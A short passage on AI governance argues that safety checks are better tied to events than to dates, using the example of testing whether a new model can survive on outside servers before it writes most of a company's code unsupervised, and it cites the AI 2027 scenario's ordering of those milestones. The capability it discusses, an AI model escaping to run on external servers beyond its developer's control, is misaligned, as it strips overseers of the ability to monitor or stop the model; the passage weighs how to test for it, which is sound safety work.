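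Dates matter less when an event triggers the action. A company could require testers to check whether any new model could survive on outside servers before letting it write most of the company's code without supervision. This rule works equally well in 2027 and 2032, because the company runs the test when it has the model. But the order of the milestones matters a great deal. AI 2027 puts the ability to survive on outside servers two months before the superhuman coder, so a test when the coder arrives would find that ability in time. If models could survive on outside servers long before they could do most of the coding, the company would run its first test after the danger had begun.
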